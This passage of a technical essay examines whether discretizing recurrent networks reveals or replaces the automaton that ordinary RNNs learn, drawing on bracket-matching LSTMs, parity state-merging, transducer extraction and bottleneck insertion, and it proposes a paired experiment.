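The hidden Markov model, the feedforward network and the smaller LSTM need similar amounts of computation per word. The Markov model was worse than the smaller LSTM by about 0.4 bits per word on both collections, although on the Penn Treebank it had 11.4 million parameters and the LSTM only 3.6 million. It was worse than the best LSTM by more than one bit per word. Perplexity kept improving as the number of states grew to 2^16, but each doubling helped less than the one before, and Chiu and Rush suggest that their approach may not scale much further.

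These figures are only a rough guide to how well an extractable recurrent network would perform. While reading text, a hidden Markov model carries a list of up to 256 state probabilities. This list can take infinitely many values, so rounding it to a single state would lose information. But the model's next state depends only on its current state, whereas a DFA's next state can also depend on the word it reads. A strictly discrete network of the same size could therefore do better or worse.

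No experiment described so far directly measures how much discrete hidden states hurt a language model. The largest of the language models with centroids, the state-regularized Wikipedia model, kept both its cell state and its averaging. One could measure the effect directly by training a GRU language model with and without discrete hidden states, on the same text and with the same number of units.

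*N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) helps separate the effect of a finite memory from that of a small one. It restricted LSTMs to a fixed window of preceding words, starting afresh for each prediction. The first column gives the sequence length including the predicted word, so a length of 13 means a window of 12.

| Sequence length | Perplexity, one layer | Perplexity, two layers |
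|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 68 |
| 9 | 54 | 51 |
| 13 | 49 | 46 |
| unlimited | 49 | 43 |

With a window of 12 words, the one-layer network matched an LSTM with unlimited history, and the two-layer network came close. Such a network is a finite automaton by construction. Its state is the list of the last 12 words, which fits into 48 bytes, and its transition function drops the oldest word and adds the newest. But a vocabulary of only 10,000 words gives 10^48 possible states. Shortening the window to 4 words raised the perplexity to 70 and still left 10^16 possible states.

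## Whether the training reveals a solution or replaces it

A discretized network can score as well as an ordinary one and still solve the task differently. Saying that its automaton describes what the ordinary network learned can mean that the two networks give the same outputs on every string, or that their automata are the same after minimization. It can also mean that the networks share a mechanism, meaning that they keep the same information about the string in corresponding parts of their memory and update it in the same way. The mechanism must be the same for discretization to reveal a solution that the network would have found anyway. Most of the experiments described so far compare outputs or minimized automata, so they cannot show that the networks share a mechanism.

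### Why every correct network has the same minimal automaton

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two strings lead to the same state of a language's smallest DFA exactly when no ending, added to both, puts one in the language and the other outside it. Each state therefore stands for a class of strings defined by the language alone, without reference to any machine that recognizes it.

Suppose a memory-less network recognizes a regular language without error. If two strings bring it to the same hidden state, it gives the same answers for both whatever symbols follow, so the strings also lead to the same state of the smallest DFA for that language. Each hidden state the network reaches therefore corresponds to exactly one DFA state. Merging the hidden states that correspond to the same DFA state produces the smallest DFA, however the network works internally.

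Three networks that check whether a string has an even number of 1s illustrate this:

| What the hidden state records | Hidden states in use | States after minimization |
|---|---|---|
| whether the number of 1s is even or odd | 2 | 2 |
| the number of 1s, counted up to 5 and then restarted from 0 | 6 | 2 |
| whether the number of 1s is even or odd, and the latest symbol | 4 | 2 |

All three networks give the same answer on every string, but their mechanisms differ. Adding 2 to the second network's counter changes its hidden state without changing any later answer, while no fault in the first network has this effect. Only the third network could output the latest symbol.

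Two networks have the same minimal DFA exactly when they give the same outputs on every string. Finding a language's minimal DFA in a discretized network is therefore good evidence that the network has learned the language. It doesn't show how an ordinary network recognizes the same language, because any correct network would give the same DFA. The automaton before minimization is more informative, since it differs among the three parity networks.

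In practice, even the outputs often differ, because an ordinary network can drift on long strings and a thresholded one cannot. The automaton extracted from the thresholded network then describes the language correctly but the ordinary network incorrectly, so it would be little help in finding the ordinary network's mistakes, such as the email classifier's acceptance of "25.net".

### Balanced brackets: a count that moved

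The clearest evidence that discretization can replace a mechanism comes from the LSTMs that Wang and Niepert trained on brackets nested up to five deep. They used the error on strings nested six to ten deep to decide when to stop training, and tested on strings nested up to 20 deep. The table gives error rates for an ordinary LSTM, a state-regularized LSTM with five centroids, and a state-regularized LSTM with peephole connections as well. The larger training set had 22,286 strings and the smaller one 1,008.

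| Nesting depth, maximum length | LSTM, large set | Regularized, large set | Regularized with peepholes, large set | LSTM, small set | Regularized, small set | Regularized with peepholes, small set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 200 symbols | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 1 to 10, 100 symbols | 0.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 10, 200 symbols | 20.7% | 22.7% | 0.4% | 40.9% | 27.9% | 13.8% |
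| 10 to 20, 200 symbols | 34.1% | 31.3% | 0.3% | 47.9% | 35.2% | 19.6% |
| 20, 1,000 symbols | 54.3% | 54.0% | 2.0% | 51.9% | 50.8% | 38.0% |

With the large training set, the ordinary LSTM and the regularized LSTM with peepholes gave almost the same answers at depth 5, but at depth 20 the ordinary LSTM did no better than guessing.

Wang and Niepert looked for the cause by training versions with ten units and plotting the hidden and cell states as each network read one string. The ordinary LSTM recorded the number of open brackets mainly in its hidden state and less in its cell state, and both vectors drifted. The regularized network with peepholes kept the count in its cell state, which did not drift in the plot. Its hidden state moved between two values, which Wang and Niepert interpret as "accept" and "reject".

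The design follows the pushdown automaton, the standard machine for balanced brackets, which is a finite automaton that reads the top of a stack at every step. The cell state serves as the stack, and the peepholes let the gates read it. The resulting network is better for this task but a poor guide to the ordinary LSTM. Anyone who studied only the regularized network would wrongly conclude that ordinary LSTMs count brackets in the cell state and use the hidden state as a switch.

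Regularization alone did not produce the improvement. Without peepholes, the regularized network had an error rate of 54.0% at depth 20. With the large training set, it also did worse than the ordinary LSTM on strings nested up to ten deep, but with the small set it did better at every depth.

It is unknown whether peepholes alone would have been enough, because neither the 2019 paper nor the extended version by Wang and colleagues reports results for an unregularized LSTM with peepholes on this task. They do report them for palindromes, strings whose second half is the first half reversed. These networks trained on strings of up to 25 letters.

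| Longest test string | LSTM | LSTM with peepholes | Regularized LSTM | Regularized LSTM with peepholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 letters | 31.2% | 28.4% | 28.0% | 10.5% |
| 200 letters | 42.0% | 36.2% | 36.0% | 16.7% |
| 500 letters | 47.7% | 41.5% | 44.6% | 29.8% |

On the palindrome task, with strings of up to 100 letters, each change alone lowered the error by about three points, and the two together lowered it by almost 21. But the network has to remember a list of letters to recognize a palindrome, and only a count to match brackets of one kind. Peepholes alone may be more useful for counting, so the palindrome result cannot replace the missing control.

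Wang and Niepert also varied the number of centroids, using the regularized network with peepholes and the small training set:

| Nesting depth, maximum length | 2 centroids | 5 centroids | 10 centroids | 50 centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 200 symbols | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 10, 200 symbols | 3.8% | 13.8% | 15.4% | 12.8% |
| 20, 1,000 symbols | 39.9% | 38.0% | 43.2% | 41.0% |

They describe the differences as not very pronounced. This is true at depth 20, but at depth 10 the error with two centroids was less than a third of the error with any larger number. That result fits the idea that a tighter limit on the hidden state makes the network store more of the count in the cell state. They also report that the network mostly used two centroids even when it had more.

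The experiment does not rule out a count in the hidden state, because the network averaged its centroids and the position of the average could encode a number. Wang and Niepert's evidence that the count moved to the cell state is a plot for one string and an inspection of the weights. A film-review experiment also suggests that information moved to the cell state, since a two-layer regularized network classified reviews better from its last cell state than from its last hidden state.

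A GRU has no cell state for its memory to move to, but its mechanism could still change in other ways. For example, noise and an L1 penalty left only a few active units in the networks of Oliva and Lago-Fernández, and ordinary training has no comparable term that drives the other units toward inactivity.

### Ordinary networks that turn into automata

If ordinary training already produces something close to an automaton, discretization may only make it easier to see. Merrill and Tsilivis found evidence for this in simple recurrent networks with 100 units and no thresholds, centroids or noise. They trained the networks on the Tomita languages with strings of 100 symbols.

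To extract an automaton, they first built a tree with one state for each prefix of the strings in a small sample, and labelled each state with the network's answer. They then merged two states if their labels agreed and their hidden states had a cosine similarity above 0.99, and minimized the result. With 300 sample strings, this recovered the correct automaton for languages 1 to 6 in every run, and for language 7 in three of five runs.

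All the networks reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings within one or two epochs, and Merrill and Tsilivis kept training them for about twenty more. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging, but before minimization, tended to fall during the extra training, with some sharp temporary rises. For language 6, they needed far fewer sample strings to extract the correct automaton after 20 epochs than after two. The network's outputs on the test strings were the same at both points, but its internal organization was simpler at the later one.

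Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that the weights keep growing during extra epochs of training, which saturates the tanh units and brings the network closer to one with a finite number of states. Training with noise also saturates the units, but it does so by making saturation necessary for a low loss. If they are right, noise would speed up something that ordinary training does slowly. Their state counts depend on a similarity threshold, so a falling count shows that the hidden states became more alike, but not that they became identical.

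*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* follows the process from the start of training on streaming parity, a task in which the network reports after every symbol whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A network with 100 ReLU units, trained on all strings of up to ten symbols, eventually gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

The researchers extracted an automaton after each epoch, counting hidden states that coincided as one state. Early on, the automaton had few states, because the small initial weights sent most strings to nearly the same hidden state. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training string, so the network was memorizing the strings. Once the training loss reached zero, the states began to merge. When enough had merged to make the automaton finite, the error fell at the same time for all string lengths.

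The proposed cause is the continuity of the network. Suppose that two prefixes require the same future answers, and the network already answers correctly after one of them. Moving the other hidden state towards the correct one then improves its answers too, so gradient descent pulls the two together. The researchers model this interaction for a single pair of nearby hidden states and find that they merge completely only if all their future answers agree and

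```
C < N · G^(n − m)
```

Here N is the number of endings that the training data contain for both prefixes, n is the length of the shortest ending, and m is the length of the shorter prefix. G, a number below 1, is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

For example, suppose G is 0.3 and the training data contain all strings of up to ten symbols. Two prefixes of length 2 share 511 endings, including the empty one, so n is 0 and the right-hand side is 511/0.3², or about 5,700. Two prefixes of length 8 share only seven endings, but the right-hand side is 7/0.3⁸, or about 107,000. The longer prefixes therefore meet the condition more easily. In the trained networks, too, merging began only above a certain prefix length, and in all 103,460 pairs that merged, the two prefixes required the same future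 answers.

Short prefixes often keep separate states, so the finished automaton has redundant states. In the run the paper illustrates, the automaton had far more than the two states parity needs, and minimization reduced it to those two. Ordinary training thus led to the same minimal automaton that a discretized network would have, but the states before minimization were different.

Whether the states merged also depended on the amount of data and the size of the initial weights. With too little data or large initial weights, the network fitted its training strings with a tree of unmerged states and did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols. So the solution an ordinary network learns can vary even for a single architecture and task. A network whose state is exactly one of 50 centroids at each step cannot store such a tree, which needs 2,047 states for all strings of up to ten symbols.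 Discretization replaces the solution when the ordinary network would have kept the tree, but it may lead more directly to a similar result when the tree would have collapsed into an automaton.

The researchers obtained similar results with tanh units and with tasks defined by random automata. Their theory covers only pairs of hidden states that are already close, and it ignores how pairs interact through shared weights. It explains why states can merge better than it predicts which states a particular network will end up with.

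### Transducers from real data

Parity and the Tomita languages are tiny problems. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) extracts transducers from networks trained on real language data, such as inflected words. For inflection, the network reads a word with its grammatical tags and predicts the inflected form symbol by symbol. K-means then groups the hidden states, and a further step splits any group whose states make conflicting transitions on the same input symbol.

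For several languages, the extracted transducers were nearly as accurate as handwritten ones. In Cebuano, both got 86.5% of the test words right, but the extracted transducer had 280 states and the handwritten one had 30, so very different machines can be equally accurate.

The training loss for these networks included a penalty on the spectral norm of the weight matrices that update the hidden state. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and keeping it small makes the update shrink differences between hidden states, as the contraction condition for exact extraction requires. Ginn and colleagues report that the penalty made extraction more robust, which suggests that ordinary training alone did not organize the hidden states well enough for their purpose.

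The transducers also don't purely describe the networks, because their transitions for the training words use the correct outputs from the data instead of the network's predictions. This suits the aim of building an accurate transducer, but it means that the transducer's accuracy is not evidence about the network's mechanism. Papazov and colleagues provide better evidence, since metric extraction recovered complete algorithms from unconstrained networks, transducers whose matrices could hold any numbers.

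### Hidden states that blur the automaton

Results on a wider range of languages are less favourable to the idea that ordinary networks contain the minimal automaton. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 500 randomly generated regular languages, whose smallest DFAs had up to 14 states. They ran each network and the corresponding DFA on the same strings, then trained a classifier, which they call a decoder, to predict the DFA's state from the network's hidden state.

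The decoders were not very accurate, and their accuracy fell as the DFAs grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones, so the decoders were probably not too weak for the task. The researchers then merged DFA states two at a time, always choosing the pair whose merger improved the decoder's accuracy most. A few mergers were usually enough for high accuracy. In one example, the network's hidden states did not separate two of the DFA's six states, which tracked the same pattern of digits at different points in the string.

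Merging states always makes them easier to predict, because there are fewer to choose from. Michalenko and colleagues therefore compared their mergers with random ones, and the random ones improved accuracy less. They conclude that networks represent an abstraction of the smallest DFA that combines several of its states into a "superstate".

The Myhill–Nerode argument implies that in a network that recognizes the language perfectly, every hidden state corresponds to one state of the smallest DFA, so a perfect decoder must exist, even if it is very complicated. If no decoder can tell two DFA states apart, the network must make mistakes on some strings. These networks were trained only until they reached a threshold accuracy, and the abstracted machines accept every string in the language and some that are not in it. The networks plausibly blurred distinctions that rarely mattered in their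 training data, but the distinctions may instead have been present and too small or too tangled for the decoders to find.

A discretized network that recovered the full DFA for one of these languages would therefore make distinctions that the ordinary network did not. Discretization would have improved the solution, and the extracted table would be misleading about the ordinary network.

In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested the underlying assumption that hidden states with the same meaning lie close together, which they call the clustering hypothesis. They trained networks on regular languages with known automata, checked whether the hidden states of different automaton states could be separated, and clustered the hidden states with several unsupervised algorithms. The hypothesis held in most of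 the cases they examined, and the hidden states of well-trained networks were separable.

A difference in training quality could reconcile the two studies. A network that recognizes a language almost perfectly has to keep its automaton states apart, while one that stopped at a lower accuracy can confuse some of them. Neither result implies that each automaton state has only one cluster. The separate regions of hidden-state space that Casey's theorem requires may include redundant ones.

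### Inserting a bottleneck into a trained network

Between leaving a network alone and discretizing it from the start lies a third option, which is to train the network normally and discretize it afterwards with some further training. Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018) developed a version of this, quantized bottleneck insertion, in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. Their networks were policies, which choose an agent's actions in a game or control task. The method has four steps:

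1. Run the trained network and record its hidden states.
2. Train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress each hidden state into a short code and reconstruct it. Each unit of the code can take only three values, and the straight-through estimator supplies the gradient.
3. Insert the autoencoder into the recurrent loop, so that the network receives the reconstructed hidden state at the next step.
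4. Fine-tune the combined network if its performance has suffered.

The method discretizes the features of the agent's observations in the same way, and the resulting codes are the automaton's input symbols. A code with b units has at most 3^b values, and recording the codes that occur while the network runs gives the transition table. For a policy that played the video game Pong perfectly, the minimized machine had three memory states and ten observation symbols.

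The network provides different evidence before and after fine-tuning. If performance holds when the code is inserted with no further training, the original network did not depend on the details that the code discards, at least in the situations tested. The table is then a fair approximation of the original. If performance drops, the original was using some of those details, or the reconstruction errors pushed it into states it had never visited. Zeng and colleagues saw this drop when they added thresholds to a trained network.

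Fine-tuning recovers the lost performance by changing the weights, which can replace the network's original solution. Suppose a network with two units stores a bit in the first as a value near 0 or near 1, and also uses the small difference between 0 and 0.1 in that unit to record whether a rare symbol has occurred. A code with too few values rounds 0 and 0.1 to the same number, so the network fails on strings with the rare symbol. During fine-tuning, the idle second unit could learn to record the symbol instead. Performance would return to its old level, and the extracted table would correctly show that the tuned network remembers the symbol, but in a unit the original network didn't use.

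A network tuned to imitate the original's actions can still replace the original's solution, because imitation constrains the outputs but not the hidden states. Comparing average scores is an even weaker check, since two policies can earn the same score with different actions. A better check is to record the actions of the original network, the network with the untuned bottleneck and the tuned network in the same situations, and count how often they differ.

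Danesh, Koul, Fern and Khorram (2021) argue in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimization can merge states with different meanings, which makes the machine harder to understand. They instead simplify the unminimized machine only in ways that preserve the policy's decision points. In their case studies, on seven Atari games and three control tasks, this revealed features of the policies that earlier analyses had missed. The same problem appears in the parity example above, where minimization hid the difference between the three networks. The objection applies equally to networks discretized from the start.

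### The network as its own explanation

One response to the evidence is that the discretized network need not resemble an ordinary one if it is the network people will use. Provided that it meets the conditions for exact extraction, its transition table is a complete account of its behaviour. Engineers can search the table for errors, prove properties of it, or run it in place of the network. On this view, replacing the ordinary network's solution is an advantage, because the replacement is readable and does not drift.

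This argument is sound for tasks that a small automaton can solve. It weakens as the drawbacks of discrete states grow, because people may then prefer to use the ordinary network, which the table does not describe. It does not apply to state-regularized LSTMs, whose tables leave out the cell state.

The opposing view is that studying a discretized network explains only that network. Because it was trained with a different objective, its solution may not be the one an existing network uses or the one recurrent networks generally learn. The bracket experiment supports this view, because the regularized network stored its count in a different place. The Tomita experiments provide no evidence against it, because both networks were correct and would therefore share a minimal automaton even if they worked differently.

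An automaton extracted from a discretized network does not establish how an ordinary network works, but it can suggest where to look for the ordinary network's errors. If the automaton reaches a wrong state on some string, running the ordinary network on the same string takes a fraction of a second. Two networks trained on the same data may share mistakes caused by gaps in that data, and a mistake found by running the ordinary network is a real error in that network, even if another network suggested the test. Failing to find one proves little, because the ordinary network may make other mistakes that no automaton from another network would suggest.

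### A paired experiment

None of the experiments described so far compares the mechanisms of ordinary and discretized networks trained in matched pairs. Such an experiment would start with networks without external memory, such as GRUs. The two networks in each pair would have the same architecture, initial weights and training strings, but only one would have thresholds, centroids or noise.

Two ordinary networks with different initial weights may also solve a task in different ways, so comparing ordinary networks with each other would supply a baseline. We could then check whether a discretized network differs from an ordinary one more than two ordinary networks differ from each other. If ordinary networks vary a great deal, there is no single solution for discretization to reveal.

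An experimenter could compare two networks' mechanisms without relying on the minimal automaton by taking many pairs of prefixes, recording which pairs each network separates, and calculating how often the networks agree. For parity, the prefixes "11" and "1111" belong to the same state of the smallest DFA. A network that tracks only parity gives them the same hidden state, while one that counts 1s up to 5 gives them different ones. The discretized network separates two prefixes if their hidden states differ. In the ordinary network, the distance between the hidden states would have to exceed a threshold, and the experimenter should report results for several thresholds.

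Swapping hidden states would test whether an LSTM stores the bracket count in its hidden state or its cell state. The experimenter would run the network on "(((", replace its hidden state with the one it has after "(((((", leave the cell state unchanged, and then feed it ")))". If the cell state holds the count, the network should still accept. If the hidden state holds it, the network should reject, because it would behave as if two brackets were still open. A mixed result would mean that both contribute. This test would give firmer evidence than a plot of one string. It should include the LSTM with peepholes but no regularization, which is missing from the bracket experiments.

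In another arm of the experiment, the experimenter could insert a bottleneck after training and record which prefixes the network separates before the insertion, immediately after it, and after fine-tuning. A large change during fine-tuning would be direct evidence that it replaced the network's original solution.

The training data matter as much as the measurements. If the strings determine the language completely, every successful network has the same minimal automaton, whether or not it was discretized. Data that fit several automata make a better test. One example is the Bluetooth records for which Aichernig and colleagues often extracted an automaton that reproduced every record but was wrong. On such data, one could check whether ordinary and discretized networks learn the same automaton, even when it is wrong.

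Experiments should also vary the amount of data and the scale of the initial weights, since both determined whether the ordinary parity networks merged their states. With small initial weights and plenty of data, discretization might reveal an automaton that was already forming, while with large initial weights it might replace a memorized tree.
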